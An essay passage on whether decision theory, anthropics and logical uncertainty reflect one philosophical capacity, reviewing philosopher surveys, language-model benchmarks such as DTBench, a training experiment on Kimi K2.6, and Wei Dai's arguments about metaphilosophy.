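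### What philosophers answer

The largest set of expert attitudes comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 academic philosophers completed. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,071 of them answered the question about Newcomb's problem, and the other 714 skipped it or weren't familiar enough with it. Only some of them were asked about Sleeping Beauty. Of those, 429 answered and 702 skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it.

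*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an essay on the findings, breaks the answers down by speciality. Its figures for decision theorists in the table come from about a hundred mostly high-ranking departments:

| | One box | Two boxes | 1/3 for heads | 1/2 for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who answered | 31% | 39% | 28% | 19% |
| Decision theorists | 23% (of 22) | 73% (of 22) | 54% (of 13) | 8% (of 13) |

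Most of the rest gave no definite answer. On Sleeping Beauty, 40% of all who answered called themselves agnostic or undecided.

Decision theorists as a group lean towards taking both boxes and answering one third. This fits the theorems about Beauty's bets, which pair CDT with SIA. But the 54% who answered one third are only seven people, and the percentages don't show whether those seven also take both boxes. If all thirteen respondents also answered the question about Newcomb's problem, as few as one of the seven might be a two-boxer.

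The essay calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem, and many of them would presumably say the same about one-boxers. The survey can't show which group is more competent, only that specialists differ from their colleagues. Specialists may know the arguments better, or people who find two-boxing natural may be more likely to take up decision theory.

Correlations between individuals' answers would be more useful than group totals. The strongest one the survey's organisers published is 0.72, between believing in God and thinking that design explains why the universe seems fine-tuned for life. None of the correlations above 0.43 is between answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, though a weaker correlation may exist.

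A commenter on the essay found 17 groups in the survey's correlation tables in which one-boxers are at least as common as two-boxers. The groups include political communitarians (84 one-boxers to 67 two-boxers) and virtue ethicists (112 to 100), but neither thirders nor halfers. Since the tables list only the strongest correlations, this is weak evidence that answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty are unrelated. It does suggest that people's answers to Newcomb's problem have a good deal to do with things other than self-location.

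The organisers also looked for a few underlying dimensions that might explain answers across the whole survey. The largest accounted for 12.3% of the variation and seemed to reflect rationalism and belief in objective moral truths. It would measure opinion rather than ability even if it accounted for much more of the variation.

The survey has no question on logical uncertainty. The closest is whether the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can't settle, has a definite truth value. Logical uncertainty is instead about how confident to be in a statement before working out whether it is true.

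### The 2024 dataset and DTBench

Language models are easier to test than philosophers, since they will answer hundreds of questions. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, some about what a theory recommends and others about what the model itself would do. According to the summary in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, models that did better on the questions about theories were more likely to take one box. The same was true of models that did better on two measures of general ability, a broad knowledge exam called MMLU and a ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer.

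The dataset's successor, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them new and written by Oesterheld. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 407 questions of skill and 130 of attitude, and reports scores only for the skill questions. Random guessing would get 40% of these right. A second expert has checked every answer, so a perfect or nearly perfect score should be possible.

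By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was getting 98% of 407 DTBench questions right, missing about eight. At that level, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between strong models. Correlations depend on differences between scores, so DTBench is now of little use for testing whether the best models at decision theory are also the best at something else.

Older and weaker models do differ, and their skill at decision theory closely follows their general capability. Scores on DTBench's skill questions correlate with scores on TextArena, a general measure, at 0.98 among Anthropic's models and 0.87 among OpenAI's. Squaring these correlations shows that general capability could account for about 96% and 76% of the variation, which leaves little for a special capacity to explain, at least among Anthropic's models. The correlations may overstate the link, though, because each company's newer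 models tend to be better at everything.

Attitudes also vary with capability. Among Anthropic's models, skill on DTBench correlates at 0.97 with rejecting CDT's answers to the attitude questions. The correlation is 0.55 for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for all companies' models together.

For Anthropic's main models, release date predicts the attitude as well as reasoning ability does (0.97). Newer models may therefore reject CDT because they reason better, or because of something else that changed over the same period. For example, they might have learned more from online forums where one-boxing is popular, or from the output of other models that had learned from those forums.

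Oesterheld's team tested a less interesting explanation, that all the models have the same bias towards EDT and the stronger ones are just better at working out what EDT recommends. They compared skill questions and attitude questions about the same scenario. General capability still helped predict a model's attitude after they controlled for its skill on that scenario, so this explanation isn't enough by itself.

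Skill can also be uneven within decision theory. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on how language models behave in Newcomb-like problems, tested 15 models on 64 generated problems and collected 5,760 answers. The models answered 93.8% of the EDT questions correctly, but only 48.7% of the CDT questions. On the attitude questions, they favoured EDT 84% of the time.

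A model that always gave EDT's recommendation would do very well on the first set of questions and badly on the second wherever the two theories differ. A model's skill may therefore look uneven partly because of its attitude toward the theories. A fair test needs equal numbers of questions about theories the model accepts and theories it rejects.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

DTBench is one of three parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed with Anthropic. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines conceptual reasoning as the ability to handle questions where evidence is scarce, nobody can check the answer and one has to rely on argument. This is close to what Dai means by philosophical competence.

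| Part | Weight | What a model does | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments against a stated position | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences, which should be consistent | 100 |
| DTBench skill questions | 20% | Answers questions on Newcomb-like problems | 100 |

With these weights, the maximum total is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1.

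LMCA avoids relying on disputed conclusions by having models rate how good an argument is instead of judging which side is right. It contains 1,461 arguments against the positions in 560 short texts, on subjects that include decision theory, other philosophy and the risks of AI. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The ceiling is 85 because the experts don't fully agree with each other.

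A high score could also reflect an outlook shared with Emery Cooper, the researcher who rated nearly all the arguments. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. The raters agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them, so the scores probably don't reflect only one person's taste. But researchers who work on the same questions could share a taste.

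ACCoRD comes closest to testing logical uncertainty. One copy of a model might give the probability of a claim A, while another gives the probability of "A and B". The first probability should be at least as high as the second, by the same law that created the problem with the digit of pi. The index uses 567 hand-checked constraints of this kind.

But consistency is only part of the skill. A model that gives 30% to both A and "A and B" passes a consistency test, even if a sensible person would give A 90%. A test of logical uncertainty would also have to check whether the probabilities are accurate, for example by seeing whether about three in ten of the claims given 30% are true.

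The index may measure something besides general ability, because Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many other benchmarks but not on this one. The evidence is slight, since LMCA makes up most of the total and the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to answer.

Averaging three scores also doesn't show that they measure one thing. The three parts would support a common capacity only if they correlated with each other after controlling for general ability. None of them gives a separate score for anthropic reasoning.

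### Three famous puzzles and seven chatbots

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* does cover anthropics, but it measures only attitudes. In early 2026, its author asked seven models for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, and for their confidence in each. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box and answered one third.

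The author then asked about the smoking lesion problem in the same conversations. Qwen declined to give a personal answer, and the other six models chose to smoke. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends both taking one box and smoking, and some of the models mentioned it by name.

The essay suggests that SIA tends to go with EDT or FDT, and SSA with CDT. The theorems about Beauty's bets pair SIA with CDT instead. The models' answers to the three puzzles don't show whether the models account for this.

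As a follow-up, the author asked whether the models would still take one box if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to answer.

The question was meant to find out which models had a principle and which were just attracted by the large prize. DeepSeek and Grok both assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time and did the same sums:

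- Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99.
- Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01.

DeepSeek took both boxes, and Grok still took one. According to the essay, Grok's answer is the more principled. But on these figures EDT favors taking both boxes, as CDT always does, and so does UDT, because a policy of taking both is worth about $19 more. Taking one box is better under EDT only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. With the accuracy fixed at 99%, the choice becomes a test of skill for anyone who wants the most money, and Grok seems to have got it wrong. Claude assumed a reliable predictor and compared $1,001 with $1,000, and on that assumption taking one box is reasonable.

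The author acknowledges that the test was an exploration with a few prompts. The author was logged in when using two of the models, which might have affected their answers, although anonymous attempts gave much the same results. Confidence levels varied from one attempt to the next. Claude sometimes adopted the double-halfer view, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts arguing for it.

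A larger version would have the same basic problem. All three puzzles are famous, so a model may have read the answers many times. The essay lists this among its possible explanations, along with training that rewards answers people like and the possibility that the models are right. The unanimous result can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show that answers to one puzzle predict answers to another, because the answers don't vary.

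### Training a model to defect against its copies

In 2026, researchers changed one attitude in Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to see what else would change. They gave it 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against another copy of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

The model answered each version 16 times per round. The researchers graded each answer by how many points it would earn on average against the other 15. Training then made above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

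Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages (7 − 8) ÷ 15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16 ÷ 15, or about 1.07. Defectors score above the group's average of 0.5, so training strengthens defection. If all 16 answers are the same, each gets the average grade, so training changes nothing, even though each answer earns 1 point when all cooperate and 0 when all defect. The method therefore treats the other copies' choices as fixed, just as CDT does.

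After 70 rounds, Kimi was also more favourable to CDT in general discussion:

- It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory.
- On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's recommendation to CDT's, and two moved the other way.
- Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, it said yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training.

Yet Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training, when asked whether LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on UDT appeared, recommends irrational behaviour in that same dilemma. Mentioning the forum apparently brought back the old arguments for cooperating. The new attitude was strong or absent depending on how the question was worded.

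So practice in one type of game can change what a model says about abstract questions. This supports a link between behaviour and stated theory, but both concerned decision theory, and the training changed Kimi's attitude. Its answers moved towards a view that many specialists hold, which doesn't show that it became wiser or more foolish. The training was also much narrower than a company would normally use, and the researchers made choices that would produce an effect with few resources.

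### A test of skill in all three fields

A suitable test would need unpublished questions with definite answers in each field. DTBench shows how to write them for decision theory. For anthropics, one could change the Sleeping Beauty problem so that she wakes once on heads and three times on tails, then ask what each view implies. Under SIA, her credence in heads is 1/4, and it rises to 1/2 if she learns that this is the first waking. A halfer who follows SSA starts at 1/2 and moves to 3/4.

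For logical uncertainty, the test could include questions such as how likely a particular 50-digit number is to be prime. About one in 115 numbers near 10⁵⁰ is prime, so a sensible answer is a little under 1%, or about twice that if the number is odd. A computer can check almost instantly whether the number is prime, while a person or model without one has to estimate. Over hundreds of such questions, a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities would separate good estimators from bad ones.

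Changing the numbers in a famous puzzle also helps to detect memorised answers. The $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem, with the predictor's accuracy stated, is a good test because the familiar answer is wrong there. A model that does much better on the famous version than on the altered one has probably memorised the answer without learning the method.

The control questions would have to resemble the real ones in length and arithmetic. The green-rooms puzzle already has a suitable control, the version with marbles instead of copies. If people who do well with copies do equally well with marbles, the test is measuring ordinary probability. Other controls could cover unrelated mathematics, reading comprehension, and philosophical questions outside the three fields.

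Even with a good test of general ability, controlling for it can make two skills appear to share a special capacity when they don't. Take the earlier example, in which two skills each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and share nothing else, so their correlation with each other is 0.64. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability itself. Each skill will then have a correlation of 0.72 with the test, and controlling for the test leaves a correlation of (0.64 − 0.72²) ÷ (1 − 0.72²), or about 0.25, between the skills. That is higher than the 0.17 in the example where the skills did share something besides general ability. To avoid this error, researchers would need several measures of general ability and a statistical model that allows for the errors in each.

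The researchers would also need many independent test-takers. About 85 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance level. There are more language models than that, but models from the same company are closely related, and different companies train on much of the same text. People are more independent, though few know all three fields. The researchers could teach everyone the definitions first, which would reduce the advantage of people who had already read about the puzzles.

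The method used on Kimi offers a more direct test. Researchers could train a model on skill questions in decision theory alone, then see whether it improved more at anthropics and logical uncertainty than at the control questions. They could repeat this with each of the other two fields. If training in any one field helped with the other two but not with the controls, that would be much better evidence for a shared capacity than any correlation between attitudes. It would not show whether the model had gained a general ability to do philosophy or a few techniques that happen to be useful in all three fields.

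## Whether interlocking problems imply one capacity that should be studied directly

Until someone runs a training experiment like that, the case for a shared capacity depends mostly on argument. Its supporters start from the links between the three problems. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Puzzles about predictors, self-location and logical uncertainty keep turning out to be linked.
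2. The best explanation of the links is that people use one capacity, philosophical competence, on all three.
3. So there is one such capacity.
4. Understanding that capacity would do more for these problems, and for others like them, than the same effort spent on the problems themselves.
5. So people should study the capacity directly.

The worked puzzles, the theorems and the historical record support premise 1, though more strongly for choice and self-location than for logical uncertainty. Premises 2 and 4 are more doubtful, and either could be true without the other, because there might be one capacity that nobody can usefully study, or several that people can.

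### A machine that can't doubt its own prior

The best reason to believe in such a capacity comes from a machine Dai imagined in 2010, which can't question its own prior. It uses the universal prior, which gives zero probability to any world that no computer program could generate. If the real world is like that, no observation could lead the machine to suspect it, though people have. Updating multiplies a world's probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Dai concluded in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that a mind can be highly intelligent and still be incapable of philosophy.

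The machine therefore lacks whatever led people to UDT. UDT lacks it too, because a UDT agent takes its prior and values as given and never evaluates whether they are right.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) added that people can sometimes tell when a situation is unlike anything they know, and feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits. A reader replied that a Bayesian with a broad prior can do much the same. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, the Bayesian becomes almost certain that it always will. A single tails then makes the Bayesian less sure. If the Bayesian began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the spread of belief about the bias grows by about 40%. But this only moves belief between hypotheses the Bayesian already had. If all of them describe a coin with a fixed bias, no run of tosses will lead the Bayesian to consider that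 the bias changes from day to day.

Dai also said that the machine could never see that Bayesian updating is sometimes a mistake, which seems too strong. If the machine learns about counterfactual mugging before Omega tosses the coin, it will favor committing itself to paying. If it can also rewrite its own program, it will make sure that its future self doesn't update on the result of that toss. It can do this by ordinary calculation, without philosophical insight. But it can't conclude that an update it has already made was a mistake, or that its prior was wrong from the start.

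So people can question the framework they are reasoning in, and the machine can do this only in part. This is evidence that people have some ability that none of the three theories covers, but not that it is a single ability. People might come to doubt a prior after meeting a paradox, arguing with a colleague or failing to program it, and these may draw on different skills.

Dai wasn't sure where the ability came from. Perhaps nearly every kind of mind has it and utility maximisers are an odd exception, perhaps evolution produced it as a by-product of something else, or perhaps people were just lucky. If nearly every mind has it, there may be little to study beyond intelligence in general.

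Some readers doubted that philosophy is one subject. Once people settle a philosophical question, it tends to move to another field, as the questions of physics and psychology did. "Philosophy" may then be a name for whatever questions are left over, and the ability to answer them need not be a single capacity.

### Whether rationality and philosophy are the same skill

One reply is that the skills involved all merge once a thinker is good enough. Zhu (2018), in *My take on agent foundations*, was writing about the research programme that had produced logical induction, and described it as an attempt to specify "metaphilosophical competence". When Dai questioned the term, Zhu explained that rationality, competence at philosophy and competence at metaphilosophy seemed to blur into each other, so that anyone good enough at one would be good enough at all three. Zhu gave a reason for each connection:

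- Someone who understands well enough how philosophy works can do it.
- Metaphilosophy is part of philosophy, so a good enough philosopher can do metaphilosophy too.
- A good enough philosopher can work out what rationality requires, and will then act on it.
- A rational enough thinker can do philosophy, because philosophy is like science with very few data and a lot of noise. The data are intuitions about what a concept should mean, and the hypotheses are definitions that try to fit them.

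Zhu thought the last of these was the least obvious, and used logical induction to illustrate it. The logical induction paper begins with a list of properties that reasonable beliefs about mathematics should have. These properties are the data, and the rule that no efficient trader may exploit the prices is a hypothesis that fits most of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern likewise began with some conditions on rational preference and found that maximising expected utility fits them.

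Dai thought Zhu's conclusion plausible but wasn't convinced by the reasons. A person might discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently. Working out what rationality requires also doesn't make anyone want to be rational. Dai imagined a simple robot whose philosophy module can talk through a speaker but isn't connected to its motors. Good intuitions also seem to be a large part of being good at philosophy, and general rationality doesn't obviously supply them.

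In another reply, Dai said that even if researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute solved every open problem on their agenda, including decision theory and logical uncertainty, they still couldn't build an AI that was competent at philosophy. This supports studying that capacity directly, since it implies that solving the problems wouldn't be enough. But it also weakens the case for inferring a capacity from the links between the problems. Similarly, the positions in a book of chess problems may be closely connected, but the solutions don't reveal how the person who found them thinks.

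Dai also allowed that philosophical competence might be a vector, a list of scores for different skills, instead of a scalar, a single score. Someone might be good at inventing examples, average at finding flaws in arguments and bad at turning ideas into mathematics. "More competent" would then have no single meaning, and a method that improved one skill might leave the others unchanged. Dai still thought it more likely than not that enough competence at philosophy would bring enough competence at metaphilosophy.

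The philosopher Timothy Williamson goes further than Zhu in holding that philosophy already is a science, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. Dai answers that we at least have a rough formal model of good reasoning in natural science, which is updating from the universal prior, but nobody has anything comparable for philosophy. So people do understand scientific reasoning better than philosophical reasoning, but that doesn't settle whether the two use different abilities. Children can learn to catch a ball and to recognise a face without understanding how they do either.

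### Other reasons why the problems might be linked

Standard theories of rational choice describe an ideal agent that no real person or program matches. Each of the three problems arises when an agent lacks one part of this ideal, and the puzzles that link them arise when it lacks several.

| How a real agent differs from the ideal | Puzzles that result |
|---|---|
| Others can copy or predict it | Newcomb's problem; the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs |
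| It doesn't always know who, where or when it is | Sleeping Beauty; the absent-minded driver |
| It can't work out every consequence of what it knows | The digit of pi; an imperfect match between two different programs |
| It may be a copy, and doesn't know which | Newcomb's problem for someone who might be the simulation |
| It may be a copy, doesn't know which, and has a calculation left to do | The green rooms, with a digit of pi in place of the coin |

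Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agents is the most developed version of this idea. It explains the links without referring to how anyone thinks. It also fits the theorems about the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty, which would be true even if no philosopher had noticed them.

Similarly, elementary physics textbooks begin by ignoring the air, so the methods in their early chapters aren't enough to explain how parachutes, raindrops and golf balls move. Work on any one of these problems helps with the others because all three require accounting for the air, so we don't need a special mental faculty to explain the connection.

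Someone still had to notice that the usual theories relied on an ideal agent and decide that this mattered. Dai's machine lacks this ability. But the machine would be equally good evidence that the ability exists if the problems of decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty were unrelated.

Some of the links also come from how the problems were chosen. Suppose philosophy contains 1,000 puzzles and a new theory happens to help with 20 of them. Anyone who lists only those 20 will find that the theory connects them all, even if it has no bearing on the other 980. Dai's 2012 list of the problems behind UDT has this weakness. But Dai later made the good point that collecting problems this way makes progress easier to recognise, because one theory has to solve many of them at once.

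This explanation is incomplete. Game theorists studying the absent-minded driver found that choice and self-location affect each other, even though they weren't collecting puzzles for UDT.

The links might also reflect how people ask questions. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", meaning that any difficult problem would lead people there if it made them ask about their own methods. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, objected that any hard thinking leads there, and that a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. Dai's reply addressed other parts of the comment.

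Two unrelated questions illustrate Leahy's point. To find out whether a new drug works, you soon need to know how many patients are enough, and then what a probability is. To find out whether a tax is fair, you soon need to know what fairness is. In both cases you then need to know how anyone could settle a dispute about the answer, which leads to the question of how to reason when people don't agree on a method. So if every question leads to metaphilosophy, the fact that decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty lead there is no evidence that they have anything else in common.

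Of these explanations, I think the failure of the ideal agent accounts for the most. If the links come from that failure, they should stop at problems that don't involve an ideal agent, such as whether fish feel pain. If they come from a general capacity for philosophy, people who make progress on self-location should also have an advantage on the question about fish, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

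### The algorithm that finds decision theories

If there is one capacity, people who want better decision theories have to choose between working on those theories and working on the capacity that produces them. Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about this choice in a discussion of UDT.

Dai thought researchers should spend some time studying how they were solving these problems and how they came up with the questions. An AI that had only its designers' decision theory would be stuck with their mistakes, but one that could find and solve problems as they did might correct them. He therefore thought that finding the algorithm behind this ability was perhaps more important than finding a decision theory that an agent would keep after examining itself.

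Yudkowsky replied that Dai had found such a decision theory long before finding the algorithm that finds them, and he thought this was because finding the algorithm is much harder. Even an informal grasp of part of the algorithm would be immediately useful, because you could run it in your own head, and decision theory would then come easily. He therefore expected anyone making real progress on the general method to stop being confused about particular problems before finding it. He was extremely sceptical of anyone who claimed to have the method but still seemed confused about the problems. He had once tried to find the method first in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, and said it hadn't worked.

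A practical test of any proposed account of philosophical reasoning is whether the people who hold it get better at philosophy. No account has passed so far. Dai's seven open problems about UDT all remain open, and the progress on them came from people working on decision theory or self-location.

Studying the capacity directly may be worthwhile even if it is harder than solving any one problem. Suppose there are N problems, each of which takes one unit of effort to solve in the usual way. Understanding the capacity takes k units, after which each problem takes only s units. Direct study saves effort if k + Ns is less than N, or equivalently if N is greater than k ÷ (1 − s). If understanding the capacity is 100 times as hard as solving one problem and halves the effort each problem takes afterwards, direct study saves effort only if there are more than 200 problems. If it reduces the effort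 per problem by only a tenth, there must be more than 1,000. The value of s could be close to 1 because, as Dai remarks, someone might find the algorithm and be unable to run it efficiently.

The numbers are invented, but they show that links between three problems are a poor reason to study the capacity directly. Dai's case for doing so depends on there being a great many philosophical problems, and Dai believes there are. For example, an advanced AI might have to decide how to bargain, respond to threats, change itself and treat other AIs, perhaps faster than anyone could advise it.

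Dai has compared the choice to factoring a very large number, where it is better to look for a factoring algorithm than to try one divisor after another. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* makes a similar point about history. Philosophers helped to work out the scientific method, and logic for mathematics, instead of answering questions in those fields one at a time.

The history also gives Yudkowsky some support, since the general account usually came after many particular successes. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game in 1654, and Andrei Kolmogorov published the modern axioms of probability in 1933. Greek geometers were proving theorems more than 2,000 years before Gottlob Frege set out a formal system of logic in 1879. The people who described the method could learn from many correct answers, while philosophy has far fewer answers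 that everyone accepts.

Dai has a better argument that doesn't depend on saving effort. Nobody has formally defined what counts as a flaw in a decision theory or in an account of how to do philosophy, so however long researchers search, they can't be sure they have found every flaw in either. But Dai guesses that the correct account of how to do philosophy has a larger "basin of attraction" than the correct decision theory, meaning that someone who starts with a slightly wrong version will tend to correct it. People's natural way of doing philosophy plausibly improves like this, since they have found some of their own errors over the centuries, whereas their natural decision theory doesn't seem to. If that is right, it is safer to give an AI an imperfect way of doing philosophy than an imperfect decision theory.

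The guess is hard to check. People who reflect for a long time may agree and still be wrong, or may never agree. A commenter on one of Dai's later essays pointed out that the result of reflection can depend on the order in which you read things, because each book changes how you see the next. Reflection might then have many possible end points close together, and a small difference at the start could decide which one a person reaches.

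Kosoy suggested starting instead with a theory of agents, then using it to model agents that reason about philosophy, including agents that invent a theory of agents to improve their own thinking. She doubted that there would ever be a separate theory of metaphilosophy, since philosophy may just be every subject where people don't agree on what counts as success. She also pointed out that studying metaphilosophy directly doesn't avoid the difficulty it is meant to solve, because anyone who tries it has to use some way of doing philosophy. If an informal way is good enough for that, it may be good enough for decision theory.

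Another commenter on the 2023 essay, whose reply appears in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, was less worried about this circle. Programmers use an early version of a compiler, which translates code for a machine, to build the next version. Rough theories of philosophy and of good reasoning could likewise improve one another in turn. Dai was interested mainly in how people ought to do philosophy, not how they do it now, and cited the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers as a sign that they often do it badly. Many causal decision theorists would reject that example, which shows how hard it is to agree even on a standard for judging the method.

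Leahy thought people who want to improve at philosophy should practise something else. He believed people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they often check them against reality, and he expected to learn more about philosophy from building a company than from thinking about it alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and he asked for examples of people who had done it. Leahy answered that people normally learn through close contact with reality, so anyone who wants to do without it should have to explain why.

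People who work on particular problems can find their mistakes through small examples, proofs and computer simulations, even where practical experience is unlikely to help. Running a company probably won't help anyone decide whether Sleeping Beauty should answer 1/3, but an example with two payments, $10 and $20, was enough to expose the fault in UDT1. This kind of feedback is much harder to get for a general account of philosophy.

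### What direct study has produced

In 2013 Dai described two ways to build an AI that could do philosophy. A black-box design would use the minds of human philosophers without anyone understanding how they work, for example by predicting what a group of them would conclude after thinking for a long time. A white-box design would run an explicit algorithm for philosophy, which its builders would have to understand well enough to write down. Dai also allowed for designs in between, in which the builders understand part of the process and the AI learns the rest from people.

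A black box could be built before anyone had solved metaphilosophy, but it would inherit the mistakes of the people inside it. A white box might do better than those people, but nobody knows how to write one. Language models are closer to the black box because they learn from people's finished texts, though not from the thinking that produced them.

In the 2019 essay, Dai tried to say what a white box would have to do. He described philosophy as a general but extremely slow way of solving problems, and compared it to what Jürgen Schmidhuber called a general Turing machine, a type of computer that can change its answer any number of times. The machine counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and the last one is correct.

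Suppose you ask a machine like this whether some program will ever stop running. It writes "no", starts the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer is always right in the end, which no ordinary algorithm can achieve for every program. But while the answer is "no", you can't tell whether it is final. Dai thought philosophy was similar. In mathematics a proof usually ends the debate, but in philosophy people keep changing their minds in response to new arguments, and they never know whether they have reached the right answer.

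Dai then divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **Proposing.** People come up with new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **Evaluating.** They judge the ones they already have.
- **Updating.** What they have heard so far changes something in their minds, which affects what they propose next and how they judge it.

The three parts are documented unevenly in Dai's path from the clone puzzle to UDT. Mailing lists preserve the proposals and many of the evaluations, but nobody has a record of how Dai went from asking how likely heads was to asking what all the copies should do.

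This is why Dai doubted that machine learning could easily reproduce philosophy. It might be fairly easy to train a model to evaluate arguments and then search for the ones it rates most highly. But there are few examples of people having important new ideas, and nobody can observe the updating. Dai couldn't see how to be confident that leaving out new ideas and updating would be safe, especially over a long period.

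A commenter proposed building a series of better and better models of philosophy and checking them against each other and against human reasoning that the models hadn't seen. If they kept agreeing as they improved, that would be some reason to trust them. Dai replied that every model might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody would know to test. Anthropics is a plausible example, because before anyone had thought about cases where people are copied or lose memories, even a thorough test of reasoning about probability would have left out every case in which halfers and thirders disagree.

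The three-part model is useful for sorting later proposals by which part of the process they are meant to reproduce. But it only describes the process and gives no method for proposing better ideas. It would also apply about as well to detective work or bridge design.

In 2023, about ten years after taking up metaphilosophy, Dai reported having made little progress alone and knowing of almost nobody else working on it. Dai described four people who had at least considered the problem. One expected uploaded human minds to handle philosophy later, another had an unpublished idea but no time to develop it, a third kept the subject in the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to other work.

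Readers offered various explanations. One guessed that a few hundred people a year follow Dai's path into philosophy graduate school, then settle for publishing on narrower questions. Another thought more people would join if Dai had concrete results. So few people have tried that the lack of results is only weak evidence that the work is hopeless. It is also no reason to expect more from this work than from work on the problems themselves, where a similarly small group produced UDT and logical induction.

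### Proposals from 2026

Better language models have made the question more practical. In June 2026 Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI, interviewed Dai about whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems on questions about the long-term future. It also published a more hopeful guest essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, in which Bentham's Bulldog (2026) estimated a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and described several ways this might happen.

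The simplest possibility is that competence at philosophy comes with general intelligence. Evolution didn't select people for getting Newcomb's problem right, but it gave them a faculty of reason they can apply to it. AI might gain the same competence as companies make it more capable. Bentham's Bulldog didn't find this obvious, because better reasoning might only make an AI more consistent, and an AI that starts from mistaken intuitions could be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

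Another possibility is an "escalating ladder", which relies on people usually being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would train AIs to be somewhat better at philosophy than they are, by grading the AIs' reasoning on its quality rather than on whether they agree with the conclusion. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on.

The ladder depends on each generation being able to judge the one above it. If each has a 95% chance of passing on a sound standard, the chance that the standard survives ten generations is only about 60%. Recognising quality also isn't always easier than producing it. In chess, confirming that a move is the best one can take as much analysis as finding it. According to Forethought, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AIs could evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires. The conversation also covered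 whether people could tell if an AI was better at philosophy than any human.

Bentham's Bulldog thought a plan from Carl Shulman was the most promising. Researchers would train several very capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The researchers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer about philosophy.

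Sleeping Beauty is a good test of this plan. Suppose two AIs are equally accurate about the weather, elections and unproved theorems, but one gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 1/3. Their records don't favor either answer, because none of those questions involves waking twice with the same memories. Running the Sleeping Beauty experiment many times wouldn't help, because the researchers would first have to decide whether to count wakings or experiments.

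Bentham's Bulldog anticipated that good reasoning about checkable questions might not carry over to uncheckable ones. He suggested using several of these plans and trusting the answers on which they agree. Agreement between very different methods would be some evidence for an answer, but Dai's worry about shared blind spots still applies. Seven chatbots all took one box and answered one third, which shows how easily systems that learned from similar texts can agree.

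Dai's latest proposal, *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), argues that people are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies yet, and should first spend a long time fixing their flaws. These flaws include being bad at philosophy, being overconfident about it, and not understanding its nature, which leaves people unsure how to fix many of the other flaws even in principle. Dai thinks people have somehow made progress on such things over a very long time, and hopes they might continue if nobody gains the power to stop them.

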